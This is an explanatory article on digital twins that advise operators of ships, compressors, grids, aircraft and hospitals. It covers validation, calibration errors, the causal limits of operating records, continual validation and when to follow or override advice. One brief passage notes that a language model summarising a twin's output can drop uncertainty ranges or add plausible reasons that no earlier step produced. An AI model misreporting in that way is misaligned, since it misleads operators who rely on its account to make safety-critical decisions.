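# AI-driven digital twins as advisers in mission-critical operations: benefits, validation and human override

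## What a digital twin is and how it advises an operator

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as an aircraft engine, a power grid or a reactor, that takes in data from the system as it runs. Operators use the model to see the system's current state and what it will probably do next. Many twins now include machine learning, and some also propose actions, such as repairing a part or rerouting a load. An engineer, controller or commander must then decide whether to follow the proposal.

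The term "digital twin" has no agreed definition, as several experts told the committee behind the National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). The committee wrote its own, under which a twin mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a natural, engineered or social system and "is dynamically updated with data from its physical twin". The twin must also be able to make predictions that go beyond the data already in hand, and its output must inform decisions. Information must flow both ways between the physical system and the model.

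An ordinary simulation does not exchange data with a physical system. A simulation of a pump shows how pumps of that design behave under assumed conditions, while a twin follows one particular pump, including its wear and repairs. In *On Digital Twins in Defence*, Giberna, Voos and colleagues (2025) also distinguish twins from digital models and digital shadows by how data move. In a digital model, people transfer data manually in both directions. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically only from the physical system to the model. They call a system a twin only if data flow automatically both ways.

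That last criterion is a problem for any system that advises a person. If a twin recommends closing a valve and an engineer closes it, the return path runs through a person, so under the stricter reading the system is only a shadow. The National Academies allow a person in the return path, which suits advisory systems better. Under their reading, the loop is closed if live data reach the model and its output changes what happens to the machine, even if a person turns the valve. A shadow is then a model that follows the machine without influencing it.

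Giberna and colleagues trace the idea of a digital twin to 2003, when Michael Grieves presented a virtual equivalent of a physical product in a University of Michigan course on managing products from design to disposal. The name emerged around 2010 from technology planning at NASA that John Vickers co-led. NASA initially defined a digital twin as an "ultra-realistic" simulation that would mirror the life of one flying vehicle, using its sensor readings and the history of its fleet. Much of the early work was on maintaining airframes and engines. Weather forecasters had long been doing something similar, correcting a numerical model of the atmosphere with each new batch of observations.

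### From a sensor reading to a recommendation

An invented example shows how a digital twin turns data into advice. A ship is 12 days from port. One pump pushes seawater through the main engine's coolers, and a second is on standby. The chief engineer is the operator, and a digital twin of the running pump advises her.

Instruments measure the pressure on each side of the pump, the flow, the motor's power and the vibration. Software then cleans the readings by dropping impossible values, aligning their timestamps and averaging out the jitter. Mistakes can enter even at this stage, because a filter that is too strict deletes the first signs of a real fault as noise, and one that is too lax lets through readings from a faulty instrument.

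The next step is state estimation, which means working out a condition that no instrument measures directly, in this case wear. A good sign of wear is the pump's efficiency, which is its useful power (pressure rise times flow) divided by the power at its shaft. When new, this pump raised the pressure by 2.5 bar at 0.1 cubic metres a second, which is 25 kilowatts of useful power from 33.3 kilowatts at the shaft, or 75%. This week's readings of 2.3 bar and 0.094 cubic metres a second give 21.6 kilowatts from 32.8, or 66%.

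The twin does not simply adopt the 66%. It also holds a model of how such pumps wear, which predicted 70% for this week, and it blends the two:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The weight K depends on how far off each figure usually is. If the typical error is 1 percentage point for the prediction and about 1.7 for the measurement, the squares of these errors are 1 and about 3, and K is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The new estimate is 70 + 0.25 × (66 − 70) = 69%. This method is the simplest form of the Kalman filter, a standard tool in control engineering.

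Random errors cancel out over time in this formula, but steady errors build up in the estimate. Suppose weed growing on the flow meter makes it read 4% low, so the pump looks almost 3 percentage points less efficient than it is. Each update moves the estimate a quarter of the remaining way towards the wrong value, and after ten updates the estimate includes about 94% of the error.

Fault diagnosis means finding out why the pump's efficiency has fallen. A blocked inlet filter would cut the flow and raise the pressure difference across the pump. A fouled flow meter would show less flow at an unchanged pressure difference. Worn internal seals let water leak back, so flow and pressure difference both fall, as they have here. A machine-learning classifier trained on the vibration records of similar pumps also identifies worn seals as the most likely cause, with a probability of 80%. But the classifier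 can choose only among the faults labelled in its training records. If the pump has slight seal wear and a fouled meter, and that combination was never labelled, the classifier will still report "worn seals".

The twin then forecasts when the pump will fall below 60% efficiency and no longer be able to cool the engine at full power. At the usual wear rate of half a point a day, that is 18 days away. Wear rates on similar ships run from 0.3 to 1 point a day, which gives a range of 9 to 30 days. The twin puts the chance of trouble before port at 20%. Any error in the efficiency estimate carries over into this figure. If the fouling on the meter is getting worse, the twin will treat that as wear too and forecast too steep a decline.

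A forecast covers what happens if nobody intervenes. To give advice, the twin has to predict the result of each possible action and put a price on it, here in hours of delay:

- Running on to port carries a 20% chance of a 60-hour delay, or 12 hours on average.
- Slowing the ship costs 12 hours for certain and leaves a 5% chance of the same 60 hours, 15 in all.
- Overhauling the pump at sea costs no time unless the standby pump fails during the work. That has a 2% chance and would cost 200 hours, so 4 on average.

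The twin therefore ranks the overhaul first. This ranking is its recommendation, which is different from an alarm ("flow low"), a diagnosis ("worn seals") or a forecast ("18 days").

The ranking is sensitive to errors in the sensor data. Running on would be better than the overhaul if the chance of trouble before port were below 4/60, or about 7%. Suppose the twin would have put that chance at 5% with a clean flow meter. Then weed fouling the meter has reversed the advice, even though the software may be correct, and the crew will strip down a pump that would very probably have reached port.

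The chief engineer also knows that the ship will pass through a narrow strait tonight, where losing both pumps could mean running aground. The 200-hour figure doesn't account for this risk, so she partially overrides the recommendation by postponing the overhaul until the ship is in open water.

Afterwards, in the feedback step, the crew measure the old seals and record what they found, and the twin's developers correct its wear model. But once the crew have replaced the seals, nobody can observe how long the old ones would have lasted, which limits what anyone can later prove about the advice from the ship's records.

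The National Academies consider it appropriate to build a digital twin around data when data are plentiful and decisions stay within familiar conditions, but they want a mathematical model at its core when data are scarce and the twin must predict well beyond them. Many designs combine the two approaches, commonly through a surrogate model. This is a fast model, often a neural network, that approximates a slow physics simulation so that the twin can compare many possible actions in the time available. A surrogate reproduces the errors of the simulation it learned from and adds its own, especially outside the conditions in its training data.

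Language models are the newest addition. At the end of the chain, a language model can turn the chief engineer's typed question into a query and the ranked options into sentences. It can also leave out the range of 9 to 30 days or give a plausible reason that no earlier step produced, and its fluent wording makes either error hard to notice. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes another use, in a twin of UK airspace where language models write traffic scenarios for training AI control agents.

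### From information to unsupervised action

The pump twin recommends actions, but it could do less than that or much more. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started from four functions that a machine can take over (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and graded systems by how much authority the human user keeps. Authority here means being able to decide without the other party's approval. A later EASA summary (2026) also includes a Level 0, for automation that has no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions.

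| EASA level | What the system does | User's authority | The same level on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Not affected | Sorts and archives pump readings |
| 1A | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full | Estimates wear and forecasts its course |
| 1B | Supports the choice of an action | Full | Ranks the three options |
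| 2A | Decides and acts under direction; the user can check every decision and step in on every action | Full | Prepares a pump changeover, then carries it out as the engineer directs |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions by itself under supervision; the user can step in on every action | Partial | Changes pumps by itself while the engineer watches |
| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited | Runs the cooling system and alerts an engineer ashore |
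| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | Runs the cooling system alone |

For advice, the most important boundary on EASA's scale is between levels 1A and 1B. A system stays at 1A if it only makes predictions, however elaborate, and reaches 1B once it helps the user choose among courses of action, even if it offers a single suggestion to accept or amend. EASA grades a system by the highest level it can reach and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. The scale covers only systems with a machine-learning component, so a pump twin built purely on physics could give the same recommendation and have no level.

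Keane and colleagues place their airspace twin at about Level 1A, because it shows how a proposed instruction to an aircraft would affect the traffic. The AI control agents that train inside it fall between Levels 2 and 3. EASA's (2026) draft guidance for Level 3, which covers operations where the human is remote or absent, was open for comment until August. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to public comments on its first proposed AI regulations.

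These levels measure formal authority, not influence. A chief engineer who accepts every recommendation because she has no time to check them still has full formal authority, but the ship behaves much as it would at Level 2. EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### Where operators use twins

The table lists the main uses in defence and industry. The entries for reactors, grids and plants describe typical designs. Several of the systems called twins would count as models or shadows under the definitions above.

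| Setting | What the twin represents | Where its data come from | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence: maintenance | One aircraft, vehicle or ship | Sensors, usage records, inspections | Which work to do, and when |
| Defence: planning | Terrain, weather and threats | Maps, forecasts, intelligence | A comparison of possible plans |
| Defence: training | Equipment and surroundings | Recorded or invented scenarios | Practice, with no live advice |
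| Defence: command | Forces and equipment during a mission | Sensors on vehicles, aircraft and soldiers | A current picture, forecasts and sometimes options |
| Nuclear reactors | Core and cooling circuits | Plant instruments | Estimates of unmeasured conditions; possible control actions |
| Power grids | Lines, generators and demand | Meters and switches | Warnings of overload; ways to reroute power |
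| Process plants | Pumps, furnaces, columns | Instruments and laboratory samples | Fault warnings; suggested settings |
| Airspace | Aircraft, sectors and wind | Recorded radar, instructions and weather | Predicted flight paths |

Digital twins have the longest history in maintenance. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's Airframe Digital Twin programme aimed to show operators what work each aircraft needs and when, so that they avoid structural failure and unnecessary time on the ground. Even in maintenance, the National Academies found in 2024 that significant gaps remained before the Department of Defense could adopt the approach. The airspace twin was not yet even a digital shadow at the start of 2026, because it ran on recorded data and its live one-way feed was still in development. Military users also face a problem that power stations do not. Giberna and colleagues point out that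 forces may cut their own communications to stay hidden, and simulation then has to fill the gaps in the data.

The National Academies heard repeatedly, across several fields, that publicity about digital twins "currently outweighs the evidence base of success".

### The vocabulary of validation and trust

Engineers check a twin in three ways. Verification tests whether the software correctly solves the intended equations, and would catch a program that confuses bar with pascal. Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real system for a stated use. A pump twin accurate enough to schedule an overhaul within the week may be useless for deciding within a minute whether to stop the pump. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction may be, and why; it produced the range of 9 to 30 days. Engineers need to check these estimates too. If the twin gives a 20% chance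 of failure for each of a hundred voyages, the pump should fail on about twenty of them.

Tuning cannot remove some errors. If the wear model leaves out the sand in coastal water, no single wear rate will make it accurate both at sea and near shore. Engineers call the remaining error model discrepancy. A twin can also be inaccurate outside its training domain, which is the range of conditions in the data developers used to build the model. A twin trained on data from ships in the North Atlantic may perform badly in the Gulf, and the screen may not show it.

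The National Academies call for these checks to continue for as long as the twin is in use, because new seals, a different flow meter or a software update each produce a system that nobody has yet validated. They also note that the right measure of error depends on the use. On a ship far from port, for example, the worst error may matter more than the average one. Developers can keep track of what they have shown and what they have assumed by writing an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim such as "this twin is accurate enough for maintenance planning" to the evidence for it.

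The remaining terms concern the operator. Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so researchers can ask operators about trust but have to observe reliance. An engineer who distrusts the twin may still rely on it because she has nothing else to go on. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In this literature, misuse means relying on a system when one should not, as when a crew strips down a sound pump on the twin's advice. The term does not imply malice. Disuse means ignoring a system that is right, often after a run of false alarms. EASA warns regulators about both over-trust and under-trust.

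Automation bias is one way that misuse occurs. The operator accepts the machine's output instead of looking for evidence herself, and never sends anyone to check the flow meter. An override is a human decision to reject, change or stop what the system recommends or does. It can correct a machine's error or introduce a human one, and the outcome of a single case seldom shows which happened. If the standby pump fails during the overhaul, the recommendation may still have been the best available, since the twin estimated a 2% chance of that failure. If the crew ignore the warning and the old pump reaches port, that is little evidence that they were right, because the twin estimated an 80% chance that it would.

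## What operating records can prove about a twin

Developers usually check a twin by comparing its predictions with the log of the machine it represents. If the pump twin has forecast each week's efficiency to within a point for two years, the chief engineer has good reason to trust its forecast for next week, but less reason to trust its advice. The developers tuned the twin to match such records, and tuning can make a wrong model fit them. The log also covers only the actions that crews took, whereas advice depends on what would have happened if they had acted differently.

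### How tuning can hide an error

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches measurements. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published the standard way of writing the problem down in 2001. In its simplest form it is:

observation = model(inputs, parameters) + discrepancy(inputs) + noise

The inputs are conditions someone can set or measure, such as the pump's speed. The parameters are properties nobody can measure directly, such as how fast the seals wear. Noise is random error in the instruments. The discrepancy is the error that no tuning can remove. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown smooth curve that may change with the inputs, and estimate it together with the parameters.

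Suppose wear on the pump's seals lowers its efficiency by 0.4 points a day in open water and 0.8 points a day in sandy coastal water. The wear model has a single parameter, the daily wear rate, and no term for sand. The ship spends a quarter of every month near the coast, so its monthly records average 0.5 points a day (0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8). Calibration sets the parameter to 0.5, and the model then matches every month in the log, although the seals don't wear at that rate in either kind of water. Now suppose the last 12 days of the voyage follow a sandy coast. The twin forecasts that the pump will take 18 days to fall from 69% to 60%, by which time the ship will be in port. At 0.8 points a day, it will take about 11, and the engine will lose cooling capacity before the ship arrives.

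Adding a discrepancy term does not fix this by itself. A wear rate of 0.5 with no discrepancy fits the monthly records perfectly, but so does 0.4 with a discrepancy of 0.1, or 0.3 with 0.2. The review *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) calls this ambiguity inevitable, because many combinations of parameter and discrepancy produce the same field data. Without a discrepancy term, calibration forces a model with the wrong structure to fit, as *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains, and the parameters absorb the error. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), the fitted parameters are guaranteed to converge to their true physical values only if there is no discrepancy, or if it averages zero and does not depend on the parameters or inputs.

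More data of the same kind may not make a model's parameters more accurate. In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, Li and Xiong (2026) invented a physical system and an imperfect model of it, so they knew that the true parameter value was 2.5, within an allowed range of 1.5 to 3.5. They calibrated the model by the Kennedy–O'Hagan method, 50 times at each of three sample sizes. The typical error in the parameter was 0.49 with 11 noisy observations, 0.50 with 31 and 0.54 with 61. A random guess within the allowed range would have had a typical error of 0.58.

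The researchers' own method reduced the error to about 0.01. It splits the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value and a part caused by using a wrong value, and it requires the remaining part to average to a number fixed in advance, by default zero. In this invented system the average was zero. In another example, where it was not, the error stayed at about 0.01, so the method seems to work even when that assumption is somewhat wrong. Still, the improvement comes from an assumption about the discrepancy that the researchers did not get from the observations.

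Li and Xiong also tested predictions beyond the data by fitting the invented model on inputs from 0 to 1 and predicting from −1 to 2. Ordinary least-squares calibration and their own method both tracked the system well inside the fitted range, so either would have passed a comparison with the records. Their method stayed closer to the true system outside that range. They repeated the test on 100 measurements of chip-making machine mirrors, which lose reflectivity when heated. (The model used no live data, and the company had altered the figures for confidentiality.) They calibrated on samples heated to 400 degrees or less and predicted the hotter ones, because hot tests are costly and can damage the mirrors. Their method predicted the hotter samples accurately and clearly outperformed the older methods.

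A badly calibrated model can still be useful. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, accept that the approach is unstable for finding parameters but describe it as more robust for predicting how the system responds. If a ship keeps to its usual routes, a wrong wear rate in its twin may never matter. But operators most want advice when conditions are unusual. In *Opportunities and Challenges for Digital Twins in Engineering* (2023), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, Karthik Duraisamy of the University of Michigan said that developers often do not set up their models to handle rare events. Charles Farrar of Los Alamos National Laboratory said that a model's assumptions and data define the domain in which people can have confidence in its answers, and that confidence may vary even within that domain.

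Some important quantities never appear in the records. A discrepancy curve fitted to the pump's outlet pressure corrects the predicted pressure, but not the predicted temperature deep inside a bearing, where there is no sensor. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) makes this objection to the Kennedy–O'Hagan approach and adds that even if someone proposed a correction for the unobserved quantity, validation could not test it.

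More varied data can help distinguish a wrong parameter from a wrong model. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* recommends calibrating against several outputs or several operating conditions at once. If the ship's engineers had logged open-water and coastal days separately, the missing sand would have shown up immediately, but they would first have had to suspect that location mattered.

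### What would have happened otherwise

Even if a twin fits varied records perfectly, the fit doesn't show that its advice is good. Advice to "cut the load" is good only if cutting the load would lead to a better outcome than the alternatives, and the log records only one outcome for each event.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) defines a twin as interventionally correct if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, it simulates the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as would follow in reality if somebody took those actions. A twin can meet this definition without correctly predicting each individual case.

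They illustrate the difficulty with a twin of a car. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. Drivers know roughly how old their pads are, and those with old pads avoid braking hard. The fleet's records don't include pad age, so hard braking looks effective, and a twin that leaves out worn pads will match the records better than one that includes them. Pad age is an unmeasured confounder, meaning that it influenced both the action and the outcome but is absent from the records.

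A hypothetical example shows how much uncertainty this can create. A gas compressor has given 1,000 vibration warnings. Operators cut the load after 700 of them, and 630 of those ended safely. They left the load unchanged after the other 300. A twin now recommends cutting the load after every warning. What share of the 1,000 would have ended safely if operators had cut it every time?

Cutting the load ended safely in 630 of the 700 episodes where operators tried it, but that 90% applies to all 1,000 episodes only if the other 300 were of the same kind. Cutting the load reduces the flow through a compressor, and too little flow can cause surge, a violent reversal of the flow. Perhaps the operators held the load in those 300 episodes because they could hear that the machine was close to surge, which the log doesn't record. Then a cut might have ended safely in only 20 of them, and the true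 share would be 650 in 1,000, or 65%. The log would be the same if the operators had held the load because they were busy with something else, but then a cut might have ended safely in 270 of the 300, and the true share would be 90%.

Cornish and colleagues prove the general result that, if operators sometimes did something other than the action in question, the records alone cannot determine what that action would have led to, however many records there are. Their proof formalizes the two stories about the compressor by keeping every recorded outcome and changing only the unobserved ones. The result is well known in the study of cause and effect, but they found it less familiar among people who work on digital twins. The result implies that no test using only operating records can certify a twin as interventionally correct unless the tester also makes assumptions about how the records arose.

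Records can still show that a twin is wrong. If operators had always cut the load, the 630 safe episodes would still have been safe, and anywhere from none to all of the 300 episodes in which they did not cut it would have ended safely. The share of safe episodes would therefore have been between 630 and 930 in 1,000, or 63% to 93%. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this type in 1990. A twin that predicts 95% is wrong about these warnings, whatever the operators heard. The records cannot rule out a twin that predicts 65% or one that predicts 90%. Someone who compared both predictions only with the observed 90% would have rejected the first twin and accepted the second without good grounds.

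The calculation so far treats the 1,000 warnings as the whole population. If they are a sample from a longer series, the upper limit needs a margin for chance. The usual margin for a percentage is about 1.6 points here, which raises the limit to 94.6%. The records still refute the prediction of 95%, but narrowly. Cornish and colleagues use a more cautious margin, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for a sample of any size. Here that margin is 4.3 points, which raises the limit to 97.3%, so the records would no longer refute the prediction.

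The bounds are 30 points apart because operators did not cut the load in 30% of cases. If they had cut it after 950 warnings, the gap would have been 5 points. So records constrain a twin's predictions most tightly for actions that operators nearly always take, and not at all for actions that nobody has tried.

Giving advice also requires comparing actions. Suppose 240 of the 300 episodes in which operators held the load ended safely. If operators had never cut the load, between 24% and 94% of all episodes would have ended safely. Always cutting could therefore be anywhere from 31 points worse than never cutting to 69 points better. With two actions and an outcome that is either safe or unsafe, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Without further assumptions, the records can never show which of the two actions is better overall.

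### A test on hospital records

Cornish and colleagues applied their method to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. Pulse starts with a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rate, and simulates what happens under treatment. In this test it received no further data from the patient, so it was not working as a full twin. Earlier assessments had compared its output with values from the medical literature and expert opinion.

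The records covered 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whom a Boston hospital treated between 2001 and 2012. The researchers looked at two treatments, intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, in each of the first four hours. Each treatment had five dose levels, so doctors had 25 possible actions an hour and 390,625 possible sequences over the four hours. Few patients received exactly the same sequence, so Manski's original bounds are often very wide.

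To narrow them, the researchers asked about smaller groups, defined partly by readings taken during treatment. They included a patient if the readings matched the group for as long as the real treatment matched the sequence under test. If the treatment later diverged, they filled in the best or worst possible outcome. Blood levels and temperatures have no natural best or worst value, so the researchers set the lower and upper limits for each quantity at the 20th and 80th percentiles of a set of patients held back for planning.

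The study used 583 patients to choose the hypotheses and kept 11,094 for the tests. A hypothesis might be that, for women in a certain age group on certain doses, the average sodium level in Pulse is no higher than the records allow. The study ran 26,115 simulations to test 1,442 such hypotheses and rejected 85, or about 6%, covering nine of the 14 quantities. The tests were strict enough that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%. A less cautious statistical method rejected 281. With Manski's original bounds, which ignore readings taken during treatment, only 22 of 690 hypotheses were rejected.

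The rejections show that Pulse consistently put chloride levels and skin temperature too low, and sodium and glucose too high. A developer would therefore know where to look for faults, and a doctor would know which outputs to discount. Nearly all of the rejections involved the ten quantities that Pulse started from default values. The tests rejected 83 of the 882 hypotheses about these quantities, but only 2 of the 560 about heart rate, breathing rate and two measures of blood pressure, which Pulse started from the patient's own values. Some of the error may therefore come from incorrect starting values rather than from simulating the treatment badly. A full twin that kept estimating the patient's state might avoid that part of the error.

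The tests rejected none of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate. That does not validate Pulse for heart rate, because the bounds may have been too wide to expose an error.

The researchers also showed that comparing a twin directly with records can mislead. They plotted Pulse's averages for bicarbonate, a substance that controls the acidity of blood, against the records for two groups of patients. Pulse was closer to the records in the group where the bounds refuted it than in the other group, where hidden differences between patients could explain the larger gap.

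### Adding something to the records

These limits apply when engineers rely on operating records alone, without further assumptions. Often they can also run experiments, draw on their knowledge of physics, and restrict what they use the twin for.

The most direct remedy is a planned experiment in which operators toss a coin to choose the action after every warning for which both actions seem acceptable. The sound of the machine then can't affect the choice, and the safe share after a cut is a fair estimate of what cutting does in such cases. Records like these can support a twin as well as refute it. But by the usual statistical standards, telling a 90% safe share from a 95% one takes about 430 warnings under each action, and about 43 of the episodes under the worse action would end badly. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*,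 notes that randomised trials in medicine can be expensive, slow or unethical, and the same is true of trials on a compressor that could injure people. The results also wouldn't apply to the warnings for which operators refused to toss the coin, which may include the most dangerous ones.

Smaller experiments can test parts of the twin. The ship's crew could inspect the seals before and after a coastal leg to see how sand affects them without risking the engine. But Farrar warned that validation data are often hard and costly to get, and that the loads a structure meets in service are difficult to reproduce.

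Operators could also record more of what they know. If the compressor's log included how close the machine was to surge, analysts could compare each cut or hold with others of the same kind made in similar conditions. This would remove confounding from the recorded factors. Cornish and colleagues point out that an unrecorded factor may remain, such as the weather in the car example, and that this can rarely be ruled out.

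Physical laws can narrow the bounds as well. Suppose flow readings show that in 100 of the 300 episodes with the load held, the compressor was far from surge and the vibration was already fading. Engineers might judge that a cut could not have made those episodes end badly. If they are right about the physics, at least 730 of the 1,000 episodes would have ended safely with a cut, so the bounds become 73% and 93%, and the twin that predicts 65% is wrong.

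Cornish and colleagues prove that there is no unmeasured confounding if the recorded history and the chosen actions completely determine the outcome, since no hidden factor is left to affect it. They think this may be a reasonable assumption in some low-level physics and engineering settings. It might hold for the pressure drop along a clean, well-instrumented pipe. The ship's pump also obeys the laws of physics, but the assumption fails there because nobody records the sand in the water or the true state of the seals.

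The National Academies consider models that combine physics with data a productive way forward, but found that key gaps in theory and methods limit how well these models work in practice. They also found that methods for judging a model's accuracy are mature for some equation-based models of a single component or a single kind of physics, but less mature for purely data-based models and for systems in which several kinds of physics interact. Many operational twins are of these last two kinds.

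Restricting the twin to a narrow use is promising because operating records can test narrow claims. The National Academies also recommend that developers build a twin at the level of detail that suits its purpose. Records can test a forecast of what will happen if the crew carry on as usual, because the crew usually do. They can also test some recommendations. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 warnings came with a rising oil temperature, and that operators cut the load after 392 of these, with 380 safe endings. If operators had cut the load after all 400, between 380 and 388 would have ended safely, or 95% to 97%. That result is close to a validation and requires no assumptions about why the operators acted as they did, so a developer could put it in an assurance case.

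For the other 600 warnings, the bounds are 42% and 90%. Operators disagreed or hesitated over these, so advice could change what they do. In the 400 warnings, they already cut the load 98% of the time, so a twin that recommends cutting it adds little.

### Keeping a validation up to date

Cornish and colleagues assume that the system behaves in use as it did when they collected the records. If the machine or the model changes, a validation can stop being valid without anyone noticing. For this reason, the National Academies want checks to continue throughout a twin's use. They see a gap between the problems that traditional methods address and those that twins will raise. They list continual validation and validation outside familiar conditions among the areas that need research, and call for work on how far a twin can run such checks automatically while in operation. They also found a lack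 of standards for reporting the results for models based on machine learning or other empirical methods. At the 2023 workshop, Dinakar Deshmukh of General Electric said that models may not keep their level of confidence once in production, and wanted "guardrails" that constantly compare a twin's output with what happens.

The simplest safeguard is to keep calculating the ordinary error measures during operation. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) does this in a case study and treats a growing gap between prediction and measurement as a sign that the model is no longer valid. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) argues that this is not enough and recommends adding formal tests for drift, meaning a change in the data or in the relationship the model has learned.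 It describes continual validation as a way both to decide when to update the twin and to check each update before the twin uses it to inform decisions. It also finds that earlier reviews offer limited evidence on how to build continual validation into a twin that runs automatically.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, built a system that does both jobs. Its predictive model is a neural network, and a controller acts on the predictions without asking an operator. It works as follows:

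1. For each new measurement, software calculates how training would adjust the network to reduce its latest error. While the network is accurate, these adjustments vary around a stable average. A lasting shift in them triggers an alarm.
2. The software collects a batch of fresh data and retrains a copy of the network, while the old one stays in use. To avoid erasing what the network has already learned, it trains only a small set of added weights, in one case 7,476 alongside an original network of about 797,000.
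3. Both versions then predict a further batch that neither has trained on. The copy takes over only if it is better by a statistically significant margin.
4. If three attempts in a row fail, the system can stop and call for a human.

In 30 runs on a simple simulated system, this version missed no changes and raised false alarms in three runs, all under noisy conditions. Retraining the whole network instead led to a missed change in 9 of the 30 runs, and retraining only its last layer led to false alarms in 23.

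The drawback of this caution was that the outdated network stayed in control while the software gathered data and tested the replacement. Networks that updated at every step generally followed the target more closely and broke fewer limits over the whole run. The researchers also tried their system on metal 3D printing, with the properties of the steel changing gradually, and it controlled the process better than the alternatives they tried. The printer was simulated, so the method has not yet been tested on a real machine with failing sensors and irregular maintenance.

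Such a method can react faster when it gets data more often. In the printing example, it needed 350 samples after an alarm to retrain and test a new network, and another 700 to reset the alarm. At one reading a minute, collecting 350 samples takes about six hours. At one a day, it takes almost a year, and a pump's seals may fail before then.

The paired test also relies on accurate instruments. If weed is fouling the flow meter, a retrained network that has learned the meter's error will predict the meter's next readings better than the old network. It will pass the test even though it has made the twin less accurate. Only an independent check, such as a second meter or an inspection of the seals, would reveal this.

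The test also provides no evidence about actions that nobody took, since it compares predictions with what happened after the operators' actual choices. A trusted twin can make this problem worse over time. If the compressor's operators start to follow the advice and cut the load after every warning, the log will soon show precisely how often cutting ends safely, but it will contain no new cases in which they held the load. If the machine then changes so that holding becomes the better choice, the records will not show it.

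Updates also affect the operator. The National Academies found that, for a twin to earn trust, its users need clear information about any update and how it changes the validation results. A chief engineer may have learned over two years that the twin underestimates how long seals last in cold water, and so become used to waiting a few days longer than it recommends. If a software update corrects the error and nobody tells her, waiting those extra days will put the pump at risk.

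## When following or overriding advice improves the outcome

Even a well-validated twin sometimes gives wrong advice, and the operator has to act before she knows whether the advice is right. Whether she should follow it depends on how likely it is to be right in that case, and on how much harm would come from following wrong advice or overriding right advice.

### Why most warnings of a rare fault are false

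Consider a twin that checks a compressor every hour for a fault that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The twin detects 95% of the faults and gives a false alarm in 2% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 checks, or about 11 years, its average record would be:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| No warning | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
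| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 warnings, about 4.5%, are correct. Healthy checks are so common that the 2% that trigger false warnings far outnumber the 95% of faulty checks that trigger correct ones. Collision warnings in cars have the same problem because collisions are rare, according to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Even if the compressor twin's developers cut its false alarms tenfold, about two in three warnings would still be false.

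The 4.5% depends on how common the fault is. If the developers test the same twin on cases where half are faults, about 98% of its warnings will be right. A twin can therefore do well in testing and still produce mostly false alarms in the plant.

### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such cases. Suppose acting costs C whether or not the fault is real, and prevents a loss L if it is. If a fault has probability p, the average loss from doing nothing is p × L, so acting is better on average when p is greater than C/L.

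Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is $60/$600, or 10%, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his warnings may then be false.

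Suppose that stopping the compressor to deal with a possible fault loses 2 hours of production and that a neglected fault loses 100. C/L is then 2%. Since 4.5% of the warnings are right, the operator should act on every one, although she will nearly always find nothing. Over the 100,000 checks, ignoring the twin would lose 10,000 hours (100 faults at 100 hours each). Acting on every warning would lose 4,686 hours, of which 4,186 come from stoppages and 500 from the five faults that the twin misses. If each stoppage lost 5 hours instead, the total would be 10,965 hours, and the plant would do better to switch the warnings off.

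This calculation assumes that acting always prevents the loss. If acting worked only 40% of the time, the operator would need at least a 5% chance of a fault to justify a 2-hour stoppage, and the chance after a warning is slightly lower than that. So she has to know how often acting prevents the loss, which she often cannot learn from operating records.

A quick inspection before deciding can produce a better outcome than either policy. If a 15-minute inspection reliably distinguished real faults from false alarms, the operator could inspect after every warning and stop the machine only for the 95 real faults. This would reduce the total to about 1,210 hours.

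### How false alarms wear down compliance

The operator gets a warning about every two days and doesn't see the 11-year table. There is a 39% chance that her first 20 warnings will all be false. If they are, she could reasonably conclude after those 40 days that the twin is useless.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments with 256 people. Most participants left many alarms unanswered when half or fewer were right, but this happened much less when they could check the alarms against other data. One common habit is probability matching, which means responding to roughly the same share of alarms as are usually right. An operator who did this on the compressor would act on about 4.5% of the warnings. If she picked them at random, she would save about 240 hours over the 100,000 checks, compared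 with 5,314 if she acted on them all.

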